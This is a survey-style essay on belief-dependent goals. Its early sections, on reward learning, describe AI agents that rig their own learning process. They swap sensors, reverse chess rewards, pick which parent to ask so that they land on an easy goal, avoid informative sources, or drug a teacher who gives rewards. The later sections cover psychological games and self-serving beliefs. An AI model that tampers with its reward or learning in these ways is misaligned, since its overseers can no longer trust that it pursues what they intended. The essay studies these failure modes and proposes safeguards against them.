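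Changing *C* would work better. If the agent made itself certain that losing is good, it could lose with an accurate sensor and expect a value of 1. This plan is worth −1/3 by the agent's present credences. But the value formula uses the credences the agent will have later, and if a designer extended the formula to the earlier move of changing *C*, still using those later credences, the agent would favour the change. Whether the diamond robot used the memory machine also depended on whether it judged the plan by its present or future beliefs.

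The agent might also remove the condition itself. Hibbard proved that an agent won't choose to replace its utility function, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts a similar result from 2016. Neither result gives the agent a reason to keep a separate limit on what it may do. The manager, for example, would do better by her current utility function without her rule.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extend the condition to many steps. In this design, a reward predictor learns from the user's data, and the agent has separate beliefs about which data will arrive. A policy passes their "corruption test" if the agent expects the predictor's future credence in each candidate reward function to equal its current credence. If the agent and the predictor share the same beliefs, every policy passes automatically. If they don't,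 the agent may foresee exactly what the predictor will learn, and perhaps no policy will pass.

### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues put the condition on the learning process rather than on the agent's actions. They define a learning process as a rule that maps each complete history of actions and observations to credences over reward functions. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected reward, measured by whichever reward function it ends up with.

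A learning process is unriggable if no policy can change the expected reward function, which is the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by the agent's expected final credences. Otherwise it is riggable. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment and the agent learns about it by ordinary Bayesian updating on those facts.

Their main example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and adopts whatever goal the parent names. Whether this process is riggable depends on what the child believes about the parents:

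| The child's beliefs | Learning process |
|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be "banker" or "doctor" | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If their answers are independent, the child has an even chance of each career whomever it asks, so it can't change those odds by choosing whom to ask. But the process is still influenceable. In a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child becomes certain of a different goal depending on which parent it asks, so that world doesn't determine which goal is right. If the child knows these answers in advance, it can choose its goal by choosing which parent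 to ask.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because Bayesian updating on a fixed fact conserves expected evidence. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, they can construct an uninfluenceable one, over a large enough set of environments, that has the same expected reward function after every history and therefore the same best policy. This result offers limited reassurance because the constructed process may need strange reward functions. In their construction for the child with independent parents, the reward function for the world where both say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's.

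Unriggable learning can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally gets a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward, so that it gets 1 if its opponent wins. Either way, each colour is equally likely to be the one the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

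The swapped sensor in Everitt and Hutter's example has the same effect. If the agent's credences that losing is good and bad were equal, *B* and *C* would both give a reward of 1 a probability of 1/2, and the condition would allow the swap. The agent would gain nothing, because it has no further move in which to use what it has wrongly learned, whereas the chess player has a whole game in which to use it. The corruption test of 2018 also compares averages, so it would allow the chess player to reverse its reward. The theorem behind that test makes the stronger assumption that the average stays the same given any particular sequence of later actions and observations. This assumption excludes the reversal, but it also excludes honest play, because in both cases the agent's moves reveal which side it wants to win.

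### Choices that are worse by every candidate

With a riggable learning process, an agent may choose an action that is worse according to every reward function it is considering. Suppose the banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1 if the child asks the father, but they give 9 and 0 if the child asks the mother. The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor".

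| | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
|---|---|---|
| Banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |
| Function the child will adopt | banker's | doctor's |
| Reward the child counts | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both functions, but the child asks the mother because its reward will then be counted by the banker's function. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that the best policy for an unriggable process never does this. In such a process, the agent can't change the average of the reward functions, so a policy that is sure to do better by all of them also has a higher expected value. Conversely, for any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty.

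They also trained agents on a small grid, running a standard learning algorithm 1,000 times for each set-up. The banker's reward function gave 10 for collecting money, the doctor's gave 1 for collecting a stethoscope, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent gave each function a credence of 0.5 until it asked someone. When the mother was certain to say "banker", the agent learned to walk to her before collecting the money, for a total reward of 9.5. Going straight to the money would have given a reward of 9.9 by the banker's function, but the agent's credence in that function would have stayed at 0.5, because knowing what she would say didn't count as asking her.

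When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided them and went straight for the money. This was worth 4.9 by its own mixed reward function but −0.1 by the doctor's function. The corruption test would not have prevented this. It would have allowed the agent to take the money and forbidden it to ask either parent, because asking would predictably raise the credence in the doctor's function from 0.5 to 1. Everitt and Hutter suggest comparing the expected later credence with what it would be under a default policy. If the default is to ask the mother, asking her passes the test and avoiding both parents fails.

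A confidence threshold can produce the same avoidance. In *learning and manipulating learning*, a post introducing the paper, an AI must learn whether people want cake or death from two guards, one of whom always lies. It accepts an answer only once it is 99% sure which guard is truthful. It is already 98% sure that the red guard is, and he will probably say "cake", but death is easier to provide. The AI therefore does best to stop investigating at 98%, or to take control of the red guard and force him to say "death" before it crosses the threshold.

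### Making the learning process uninfluenceable

Armstrong and colleagues give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, which is to have the agent use the reward function it would have learned under a fixed default policy. They compare this to telling an agent to maximise the reward specified by a message in an envelope. If the message is whatever someone will write in an hour, the agent can write it itself. Doing so doesn't help if the agent has to maximise what someone would have written had nobody switched it on.

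In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. When the parents' answers were independent, the ordinary agent asked the father because he was closer. Its average reward was 5.2 by its own count, but 2.45 by what the mother would have said. The agent with the counterfactual goal took the longer walk to the mother and earned 5.0. The designers made the mother's answer the standard for these comparisons when they chose the default.

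An agent that learns the reward function directly needs accurate beliefs about how the user's data relate to what the user wants, while an agent with the counterfactual goal does not. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer has to supply this relation, because the agent never observes the true reward. If the designer assumes that all the data are honest, the agent may misread data it has tampered with. The counterfactual agent, however, may ignore a real correction if the user would not have made it under the default policy.

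*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* argues that the frameworks of Armstrong and colleagues and of Everitt and colleagues are largely translations of each other. One commenter there compares uninfluenceability to a treatment that has no effect on any individual, and the weaker property to one that has no effect on average. Reversing the chess reward fits this comparison because it changes the agent's goal after every toss but not the average. Everitt and Hutter's condition is also about averages, but it applies separately to each state an action might bring about. It restricts the agent's choices without requiring the whole learning process to be safe.

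Uninfluenceability also has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers would have to settle much of it in advance. Uninfluenceability also protects only the choice of goal. An agent that can't influence which reward function is right may still want to learn it sooner, and Everitt and colleagues note that it could forcefully interrogate the user to do so. A comment on *learning and manipulating learning* gives a simpler example. If the reward function is fixed from the start and counts how much the teacher smiles, the process is unriggable, but the agent still has a reason to drug the teacher.

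## Payoffs that depend on beliefs: psychological games and chosen beliefs

An agent with a learned goal cares about its beliefs because they determine what it pursues. People often care about beliefs more directly. A passenger who tips less than the driver expects may feel guilty, and a patient who thinks she is seriously ill suffers before she has any symptoms. Economists model some of these cases as psychological games, in which payoffs depend on beliefs but players don't choose their beliefs. In other models, the agent chooses its beliefs within limits.

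### Psychological games and their equilibrium

An ordinary game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own strategy.

Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti (1989), in *Psychological games and sequential rationality*, let beliefs into the payoffs. A player's payoff in a psychological game depends on what everyone does and also on what that player believes the others will do, what he believes they believe, and so on without end. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2024), in *Expectation vs. Reality*, set out the corresponding equilibrium as two conditions:

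- Every player's beliefs match the strategies that the players really use, and everyone is certain that everyone else's beliefs match them too.
- Given these beliefs, no player could raise his expected payoff by changing his strategy.

The beliefs stay fixed while a player compares strategies, so he can ask what he would gain by surprising someone, even though in equilibrium nobody is mistaken about anyone's strategy.

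In the 1989 paper's "bravery game," a man decides whether to be bold or timid in front of his friends. He would rather be timid, but he doesn't like to disappoint them. If *q* is the probability he thinks his friends assign to his being bold, he gets 2 − *q* from being bold and 3(1 − *q*) from being timid.

| *q* | Payoff from bold | Payoff from timid | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | timid |
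| 0.25 | 1.75 | 2.25 | timid |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | either |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 | bold |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | bold |

At *q* = 0.25 he is sure to be timid, so friends with correct beliefs would expect boldness with probability 0, not 0.25. The same reasoning excludes 0.75. That leaves equilibria at 0, 0.5 and 1, where he gets 3, 1.5 and 1. He prefers the equilibrium where everyone expects him to be timid. But if his friends expect him to be bold, he can't reach it by acting differently, even though nobody else has a decision to make. In an ordinary game with one active player, he would take the action with the highest payoff.

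Ordinary game theory can include beliefs about facts that are settled before play begins, such as how much a rival bidder values a painting. In a psychological game, the beliefs are about the players' behaviour, which is what the theory is meant to predict.

### Beliefs that change during play

In the 1989 framework, payoffs can depend only on the beliefs that players hold before the game starts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, extended it so that payoffs can also depend on beliefs updated during play and on other people's beliefs and plans. They also worked out what players can infer about each other without assuming equilibrium.

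Their main example is a game of trust. Ann can end the game at once, which gives her and Bob 1 each, or she can trust Bob. If she trusts him, he can share, which gives them 2 each, or grab, which gives him 4 and her nothing. Bob feels guilty if he lets her down. Let α be the probability Ann assigned at the outset to Bob sharing, and let β be Bob's estimate of α once she has trusted him. His guilt reduces the value of grabbing to 4 − 5β, so he prefers to share if β is above 0.4.

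Ann expects 2α from trusting Bob, so she does it only if α is at least 0.5. Bob can work this out. When she trusts him, he concludes that β is at least 0.5 and that grabbing is worth at most 1.5, and he shares. Ann can foresee this too, so she trusts him. The argument depends on Bob's belief after he has seen Ann's move, which the earlier framework couldn't represent. (The game also has two equilibria in which Ann doesn't trust Bob, with α at 0 and at 0.4, but they don't survive this reasoning.)

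Ann hasn't deceived Bob. By trusting him she gives him honest evidence about her expectations, and that evidence makes grabbing less attractive to him.

### Beliefs about one's own plan

The main definition of 2009 leaves out one belief, a player's expectation of what he himself will do. Battigalli and Dufwenberg take it up as an extension, and Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020), in *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, illustrate it with disappointment. Someone chooses between a safe sum and a gamble that pays 0 or 2 with equal odds. Her utility is

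money received − θ · max(0, money expected − money received),

where θ measures how much she minds disappointment. What she expects depends on what she planned to do. Suppose the safe sum is 0.6 and θ is 2.

| | Takes the safe sum | Gambles |
|---|---|---|
| She planned to take the safe sum, so she expects 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| She planned to gamble, so she expects 1 | −0.2 | 0 |

Whichever plan she has made, she does strictly better by keeping to it. If she cared only about money, two plans could both be best only if she were indifferent between them. Yet here she is better off with the modest plan, which is worth 0.6 to her, than with the ambitious one, which is worth 0. Making a plan is therefore one honest way to choose a belief, since the plan makes the belief true.

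Emotions, one of the three main classes of motive in the survey, include disappointment, guilt, regret, anger and anxiety. Anxiety can depend on how uncertain a person is about a future outcome. If her anxiety rises with the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, her payoff is a convex function of her credence, so she wants the news early.

Reciprocity is another class. People repay kindness with kindness, but whether an act was kind depends on what the person expected it to do. The remaining class is image concerns, where someone wants others to believe that he is clever, generous or honest. The survey also covers self-esteem and losses that people measure against their expectations.

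### Why equilibrium excludes self-deception

Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through a numerical version of another game from 1989, in which an author's proposal goes to one of two reviewers with equal odds. The hostile reviewer always rejects it, while the friendly one accepts it if he thinks the author's credence in acceptance is above 1/6. If that credence is *c*, the author gets 1 + 2*c* from an acceptance and −8*c* from a rejection, so greater confidence makes acceptance a little better and rejection much worse.

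In one equilibrium the friendly reviewer always accepts, which makes *c* equal to 0.5. The author gets 2 half the time and −4 half the time, an average of −1. If he could secretly convince himself that he had no chance, he would get 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5. Even if the friendly reviewer found out and started rejecting too, the author would get 0, still better than −1.

So he would gain from false pessimism, and the equilibrium excludes it only because its definition requires correct beliefs. That requirement is an assumption about how people reason, and it is no reason to think that an author who could change his beliefs would choose not to.

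Whether a player gains by manipulating his own beliefs can depend on whether his payoff is tied to those beliefs or to the facts they are about. Battigalli and Dufwenberg point out that Bob's payoff from grabbing can be written as 4 − 5α, using what Ann really expected, instead of 4 − 5β. He doesn't know α, but his expectation of 4 − 5α is 4 − 5β, so he behaves the same way under both formulas. The formulas give different results if Bob can manipulate his beliefs. Suppose he is certain that Ann expected him to share, but he can persuade himself that she expected nothing before he acts. The plan of forgetting and then grabbing is worth 4 under the formula with β but −1 under the formula with α, because he judges the plan while he still believes that grabbing will let her down. The diamond robot's two value formulas differed in the same way.

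Players can still influence other people in equilibrium. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe an experiment in which a player rolls a die in private, reports a number from 0 to 5 (a six counts as 0) and receives that amount in money. An audience sees only the report. The player's utility is the money minus θ times the cheating the audience suspects, where cheating is how far the report exceeds the roll.

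If θ is above 2, no equilibrium is completely honest or completely selfish. If the audience expected honesty, it would believe any report, so the player would always report 5. If it expected everyone to report 5, it would suspect an average overstatement of 2.5, and the player would do better to report 0 and avoid suspicion. In equilibrium, people therefore cheat some of the time, and the audience knows how often they cheat but not whether this player has.

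Players may also choose what to learn, or what to let others learn. In an example that Battigalli and Dufwenberg take from earlier work, a doctor must decide whether to prescribe the best treatment when doing so would reveal to an anxious patient how ill she is. The patient can be uncertain about her illness even when everyone has correct beliefs about everyone's strategy.

Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, drop the requirement that beliefs be correct. In their model, payoffs depend only on actions, but each player has a fixed way of misperceiving what the other does. Players do what is best given their misperceptions, and in equilibrium neither would do better with a different misperception. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and one is known to be always certain that the other will swerve. He drives straight on, so the other does best to swerve.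 Heller and Winter prove that every game has an equilibrium of roughly this kind, with one stubborn player and one who perceives accurately.

They also find that wishful thinking is stable in many common settings, including some forms of competition between firms, while pessimism is stable in a less common class of games. The bias gives an advantage only if others can see it and its holder is committed to it. A driver would gain nothing from certainty that nobody could detect, and might crash. The author, by contrast, does best if he keeps his pessimism to himself.

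### A prohibition that leaves no equilibrium

The payoffs so far change smoothly with belief. A prohibition with a threshold doesn't, and it can leave a game without any equilibrium.

Suppose an inspector gets a payoff of 1 from visiting a factory (*x*) and 0.5 from staying at her desk (*y*). Let *p* be the probability that the factory assigns to a visit. A rule allows only surprise visits, so it forbids *x* if *p* is above one half. In equilibrium, *p* must equal the probability that she visits.

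If *p* is at most 0.5, the rule allows a visit. A visit is worth 1 and staying at her desk only 0.5, so she is certain to visit, and the correct belief would be *p* = 1. If *p* is above 0.5, she has to stay at her desk, and the correct belief would be *p* = 0. Her belief is therefore wrong in both cases. A mixed strategy doesn't help, because she would mix only if she were indifferent, and she isn't indifferent at any value of *p*.

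In a variant without the ban, *x* is worth 1 − *p*, so its payoff falls as the visit becomes less of a surprise. She prefers to visit if *p* is below 0.5, prefers to stay at her desk if it is above 0.5, and is indifferent at exactly 0.5. The only equilibrium is for her to visit half the time and for the factory to expect this, because its belief is then correct and she has no reason to change.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg's 2009 theorem explains the difference. It guarantees at least one equilibrium if the payoffs are continuous, meaning that a small enough change in beliefs makes only a small change in payoffs. As *p* rises past 0.5, 1 − *p* falls continuously through 0.5, where the inspector is indifferent. Under the ban, the value of a visit jumps from 1 to 0 without passing through 0.5, so the inspector is never indifferent.

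An equilibrium exists however steep the slope is. Let the value of a visit stay at 1 until *p* reaches 0.5, then fall in a straight line to 0 at *p* = 0.51. The value is 0.5 at *p* = 0.505, so an equilibrium exists there. With a strict threshold, making enforcement random at the boundary also restores an equilibrium. Suppose a guard turns the inspector away half the time when *p* is exactly 0.5, and a failed visit is worth 0. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average, so she is willing to attempt a visit half the time.

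Continuity is sufficient for an equilibrium but not necessary. For example, if visits were worth only 0.4 to the inspector, she would stay at her desk under any rule.

The smooth version isn't artificial either. Suppose a person chooses between a safe 0.5 and a gamble worth 1 on average, only disappointment beyond the first 0.5 bothers her, and θ is 4. If she plans to gamble with probability *p*, she expects 0.5 + 0.5*p*. Taking the safe sum is worth 0.5, since the disappointment is too small to bother her. If she gambles, she loses half the time and then suffers 4 × 0.5*p*, so gambling is worth 1 − *p*. These are the same payoffs as the inspector's. Whichever option she definitely plans to choose, she would rather choose the other. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use a case of this type to show that a person may have no definite plan worth keeping.

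The inspector's problem arises when a rule depends on a credence about the act that the rule forbids or allows. The manager deciding about contaminated goods doesn't have this problem, because her credence *q* is about what is already in the batch, and it doesn't change just because she plans to release it. At every *q*, one of the permitted acts is best for her.

### Games with yes-or-no conditions on belief

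Some theorists regard discrete conditions as the natural case. Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Language-based Games*, define payoffs on statements in a formal language, such as "Alice is certain that Bob will propose". Players can care only about differences that the language can express. If the language contains only statements about actions, the result is an ordinary game.

In Bjorndahl and colleagues' simplest example, Bob wants his proposal to be a surprise. He gets 1 if he proposes when Alice isn't expecting it or waits when she is, and 0 otherwise. In the standard continuous version, where Alice gives the proposal a probability α, he gets 1 − α from proposing and α from waiting. This version has an equilibrium at α = 0.5. Bjorndahl and colleagues think "expecting" is often closer to a category than a number, and regard the continuous version as an approximation to something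 discrete.

They prove that another of their games, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, has no equilibrium. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. But neither player wants to defect when the other expects it, so if Bob is certain that Alice will defect, defecting gives her −1, and likewise for Bob.

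Suppose Alice cooperates with positive probability. If Bob's beliefs are correct, he isn't certain that she will defect, so the ordinary payoffs apply, and under those she should never cooperate. If instead she is certain to defect, Bob knows it, and she would do better to cooperate. The cause is again the discontinuity in her payoff from defecting, which is −1 if Bob is completely certain she will defect but at least 1 if he has any doubt.

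Bjorndahl and colleagues suggest that the problem may be Nash equilibrium rather than the payoffs, since it makes no sense to require a player's strategy to be common knowledge when she wants to do something unexpected. They use a weaker standard, rationalizability. A strategy is rationalizable if a player could choose it while everyone acts rationally on their beliefs, everyone believes this, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. The players' beliefs may be wrong. Both strategies in the modified prisoner's dilemma are rationalizable. More generally, every game in their language of certainty has a rationalizable strategy if the payoffs depend on a finite list of statements. They also give a game with an infinite list in which no strategy is rationalizable. In that game, Bob wants to make a proposal that Alice doesn't suspect, doesn't suspect him of thinking she suspects,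 and so on.

The inspector's two options also pass this weaker test. She can sensibly visit if she thinks the factory isn't expecting her, and stay at her desk if she thinks it is. Neither option would pass if the rule depended on her own expectation of visiting, because she can hardly be wrong about what she is about to do.

Surprise can even occur in equilibrium if one player is mistaken about another's type. In *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2016), a player plans action *a* if she is one type and action *b* if she is another. Everyone knows this, but her opponent always takes her for the wrong type, so each type surprises him by playing as planned. If he can identify her type, the equilibrium disappears.

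### Choosing a comfortable belief

In all these games, a player's beliefs follow from the evidence or from the definition of equilibrium. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) credit George Akerlof and William Dickens as the first economists to point out, in 1982, that some beliefs are more desirable to hold than accurate ones.

Akerlof and Dickens imagined workers in a dangerous plant. At first no protection exists, and fear makes the job unpleasant. Later, safety equipment goes on sale. The workers can choose at the start how dangerous to believe the job is, but they can't change that belief afterward. Suppose, for illustration, that in the later period an accident has a true probability of 0.1 and causes a loss of 100. Equipment costing 4 prevents it, and the early fear lowers a worker's payoff by 100 times the accident probability he believes. He buys the equipment only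 if that probability is at least 0.04.

| Believed probability of an accident | Cost of fear | Later cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 (average accident cost) | 10 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 4 (equipment) | 8 |
| 0.1, the truth | 10 | 4 (equipment) | 14 |

The worker does best with the lowest estimate of the danger that still leads him to buy the equipment. If fear is twice as unpleasant, his totals are 10, 12 and 24, so he tells himself that the job is safe and later goes without protection. Akerlof and Dickens argued that a law requiring the equipment could then benefit workers who saw no need for it. In this example, the law would cut the worker's total to 4, because he would be protected even though he believed the job was safe.

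Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, in *Optimal Expectations* (2005), turned the idea into a general model. The agent enjoys looking forward to good outcomes. At the start, it chooses its beliefs once and for all to maximise its average well-being over time, calculated using the true probabilities. It then acts as though those beliefs were correct. Optimistic beliefs make anticipation more pleasant but lead to worse decisions, so the agent weighs these effects when choosing what to believe.

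In this model, some optimism always makes an agent better off. Suppose a farmer sows a share *a* of her land with a crop that succeeds only in a dry summer. The crop brings in 1,000*a* if the summer is dry and nothing otherwise, and sowing costs 500*a*². If her credence in a dry summer is *b*, she maximizes her expected profit by sowing a share *b*. The true probability is 0.5, so a farmer with accurate beliefs sows half her land and makes 125 on average.

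Suppose she believes 0.5 + *e* instead. She sows slightly too much, and her true average profit falls by 500*e*². The profit she anticipates rises by 500*e* + 500*e*². If each unit of anticipated profit adds 0.2 to her well-being, this rise adds 100*e* + 100*e*².

| Excess optimism *e* | Gain from anticipation | Loss from sowing too much | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
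| 0.05 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 4 |
| 0.125 | 14.06 | 7.81 | 6.25 |
| 0.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 0 |

The first percentage point of optimism gives her pleasure worth about twenty times what she loses through bad decisions. She does best with a credence of 0.625, and at 0.75 the losses from bad decisions cancel out all the pleasure.

The reason is general. Write U(a, b) for the expected utility of act *a* under credence *b*, a(b) for the act that maximises it, π for the true probability, and *w* for the weight on anticipation. Well-being is

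W(b) = w · U(a(b), b) + U(a(b), π).

At the truth, where *b* = π, the agent has already chosen the best act. A slight change in the act therefore makes no difference to U to a first approximation, and the slope of W is just

W′(π) = w · [u(a, good outcome) − u(a, bad outcome)].

This is positive whenever anticipation contributes to the agent's payoff and the agent prefers the good outcome. The loss from the distorted act grows only with the square of the distortion. If the available acts differ by large steps, a small enough bias usually doesn't change what the agent does, so it causes no loss. The calculation assumes that a belief matters only for comfort and for choosing well, so it leaves out any rule that permits an act only when a belief falls on one side of a threshold.

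Like the diamond robot that used the memory machine, the farmer values a plan by the beliefs she will come to hold. But her optimism stays moderate because she still has to farm based on what she believes, whereas the robot could make itself certain and do nothing more.

### Forgetting bad news

Neither of these models explains how people come to hold the beliefs that suit them. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole supplied a mechanism in *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation* (2002), in which a person can make herself less likely to remember bad news.

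Suppose a student has a 50% chance of having talent, and receives a bad report exactly when she lacks it. She forgets half of her bad reports, so 75% of the time she will later remember none. If she knows that she forgets them, then when she remembers no bad report, her credence that she has talent is 0.5/0.75, or two thirds. Her average credence is 0.75 × 2/3, or 0.5, the same as if she had remembered everything. If she instead assumes that she never received a report she doesn't remember, her credence in those cases is 1 and her average rises to 0.75.

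Forgetting of this kind is belief tampering. Conservation of expected evidence still protects people who allow for their own forgetting, as Bénabou and Henkel note of motivated reasoning in general, but it doesn't protect naive people, who fail to allow for it.

A student who isn't naive may still benefit from forgetting. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, people give up on hard projects too easily, and confidence makes up for weak willpower. Suppose she will start a demanding course only if her credence in her talent is at least 0.6. She could use her memory as the prosecutor used his investigation. If she forgot exactly two thirds of her bad reports, remembering no bad report would give her a credence of 0.6, and she would start the course five times out of six.

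Unlike the prosecutor, she can't fix the odds in advance, because she decides whether to forget after reading the report. If forgetting is easy and she wants her later self to take the course, she will forget every bad report. Remembering no bad news then gives her no information about her talent, so her credence stays at 0.5 and she never starts the course, even if she is talented.

This is a game between a person's earlier and later selves, and it can have more than one equilibrium. Bénabou and Henkel note that one person may settle into a habit of positive thinking while another with the same preferences faces facts. Battigalli and Dufwenberg count a later model by Bénabou and Tirole as a psychological game. In that model, people act to convince their forgetful future selves that they have good values.

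### Objections to belief as a choice

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Deciding to Believe* that nobody can acquire a belief simply by willing it. Believing something means taking it to be true, and a person can't do that while knowing that he would have adopted the belief whether or not it was true. One reply is that the choice in models of chosen belief is indirect. Akerlof and Dickens's workers, for example, could select what to read and whom to listen to. But such selection, like reading only books by believers, can shift a person's average belief only if he forgets what he did or fails to allow for it.

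It is also unclear who chooses the belief. The farmer has to know that the true probability is 0.5 to work out that 0.625 is the best thing to believe, and she then has to lose that knowledge before sowing. Defenders usually reply that nobody does the calculation, and that habit, upbringing or evolution produces roughly the beliefs it would give. This is plausible for broad traits such as confidence, but much less so for a bias fitted to each new decision.

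Another objection is that the models can explain too much, since an observer who sees the farmer sow 62.5% of her land can't tell comforting optimism from a private weather forecast. The models can also fail to explain why people avoid bad news, since an agent that could believe whatever it liked could read the news and then believe otherwise. Bénabou and Henkel report a study by Eil and Rao in which subjects who had received bad news about how their IQ ranked against others' would have paid not to learn their exact rank, while those who had received good news would have paid to learn it.

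In Bénabou and Henkel's own framework, people influence their beliefs only indirectly, by seeking or avoiding information and by remembering or forgetting it, and then they update on what remains. They also treat their past actions as evidence about what kind of person they are. A generous act can therefore serve partly to reassure the giver, and some questions become taboo because merely considering them would suggest disloyalty or a lack of faith.

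The evidence for these mechanisms is good, but it doesn't show that self-image is the whole explanation. A meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues covered 22 studies in which people could find out, usually at no cost, how their choices would affect someone else. About 40% of the 6,531 participants preferred not to know. Exley and Kessler ran a version in which participants' own money wasn't at stake, so ignorance couldn't excuse selfishness. Many still didn't look. By comparing avoidance with and without that excuse, Exley and Kessler attributed only 19% to 34% of it to self-image. The rest could reflect inattention, confusion or other motives.

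Research on memory provides more direct evidence on whether people can raise their own average credence. Bénabou and Henkel cite experiments in which people remembered good results on intelligence tests better than bad ones, and a study in which managers remembered their past performance as better than it was. People with self-serving memories ended up with higher opinions of their ability on average. A fully sophisticated Bayesian would have corrected for the missing bad news, so these people must have been at least partly naive about their own forgetting.

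## Moral preferences compared with moral constraints

The people with self-serving memories raised their average opinion of themselves by failing to allow for what they had forgotten. In Rabin's model of moral constraints, an agent can gain by influencing its beliefs without making any such mistake. The agent remembers everything, updates correctly and cares what it believes only because its beliefs determine what it may do. Rabin wrote the working paper in 1995 and reissued it in 2019 with only minor corrections. The European Economic Review has since published Rabin's *Moral constraints and self-serving beliefs* (2026). Proposition numbers here follow the working paper.

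### Two agents with the same threshold

Rabin calls the manager who weighs the harm a preference agent. Harm lowers her utility, just as a bad taste would. The manager under the rule is a rule agent, who pursues her own benefit and treats the moral demand as a limit on how she may do so. Both release the batch at any credence up to 0.2. Rabin always matches the thresholds this way, so any difference in the agents' behaviour must come from what they choose to learn.

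Before deciding, each agent may choose a test. Rabin describes a test by the credences it might produce and the probability of each, and allows only tests that leave the average credence where it started. For any test, let *x* be the probability that the agent ends up acting, *z* the probability that it acts and does harm, and *c* the cost of the test. If the activity is worth *v* and may do harm of 1, the test is worth

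*x* · *v* − *z* − *c* to the preference agent, and

*x* · *v* − *c* to the rule agent.

Both agents act alike at every credence, so any given test produces the same *x* and *z* for both. They disagree about tests only because the rule agent leaves out *z*.

### When every honest test is free

Proposition 1 covers agents that can have any honest test at no cost. The preference agent always chooses a conclusive one. Suppose some other test could leave the manager who weighs the harm with a credence of 0.1. Releasing the batch would then be worth 0.5 to her. A conclusive follow-up test would be worth 0.9 on average, because she would find the batch clean nine times in ten and release it only then. At a credence of 0.4 she would hold the batch and get 0, while a conclusive follow-up would be worth 0.6. A conclusive follow-up is worth more at every credence between 0 and 1, so a test that could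 leave her in doubt is never her best choice.

The manager under the rule wants only to maximise her chance of ending with a credence of 0.2 or less. If she ends there in a share *x* of cases, her average credence is at most 0.2*x* + (1 − *x*), because her credence in the other cases can't exceed 1. The average has to be 0.4, so *x* can't exceed 0.75.

To reach this limit, she uses a test that never flags a clean batch and misses three in eight contaminated ones. Out of 100 batches, 40 are contaminated, and the test passes all 60 clean batches and 15 contaminated ones. After a pass, her credence that the batch is contaminated is 15/75, or 0.2, so she may release it. She releases 75% of the time and does harm 15% of the time, while the manager who weighs the harm releases 60% of the time and never does any. The prosecutor designed the same kind of investigation for the judge.

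When the manager's starting credence is 0.1, the rule already allows her to release the batch, so she runs no test that could change her decision. She releases every batch and does harm 10% of the time, even though a conclusive test would be free.

| Starting credence | Preference agent releases | Preference agent does harm | Rule agent releases | Rule agent does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 0 | 100% | 10% |
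| 0.2 | 80% | 0 | 100% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0 | 75% | 15% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0 | 25% | 5% |

The rule agent does the most harm when its initial suspicion is exactly at the threshold. Above the threshold, stronger initial suspicion makes a favourable result harder to get, so the agent does less harm.

The manager who follows the rule reasons correctly. Of the batches she releases at a credence of 0.2, 20% are contaminated, so an auditor who checked her credences against the outcomes would find her credences accurate. Her bias is entirely in what she chooses to learn. To detect it, the auditor would have to ask why she used a test that misses so many contaminated batches when a better one was free.

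Her testing also does no good overall. Over 100 batches, her 75 releases bring a total benefit of 75, and the 15 contaminated ones do harm of 5 each, which is also 75. Holding every batch would have had the same net result. The totals match because the test that permits release most often leaves her exactly at the credence where the expected benefit of release equals the expected harm.

### When tests cost something

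Rabin gives a counterexample to the claim that the rule agent always acts more often than the preference agent. An activity is worth 0.5 and may do harm of 1, so both agents act if their credence in harm is 0.5 or less. They start just above that, at say 0.51. A free but weak test lowers the credence to 0.48 with probability 1/4 and otherwise raises it to 0.52. A conclusive test costs 0.2.

| | Weak test | Conclusive test |
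|---|---|---|
| Value to the preference agent | 0.005 | 0.045 |
| Value to the rule agent | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Chance of acting | 25% | 49% |
| Chance of doing harm | 12% | 0 |

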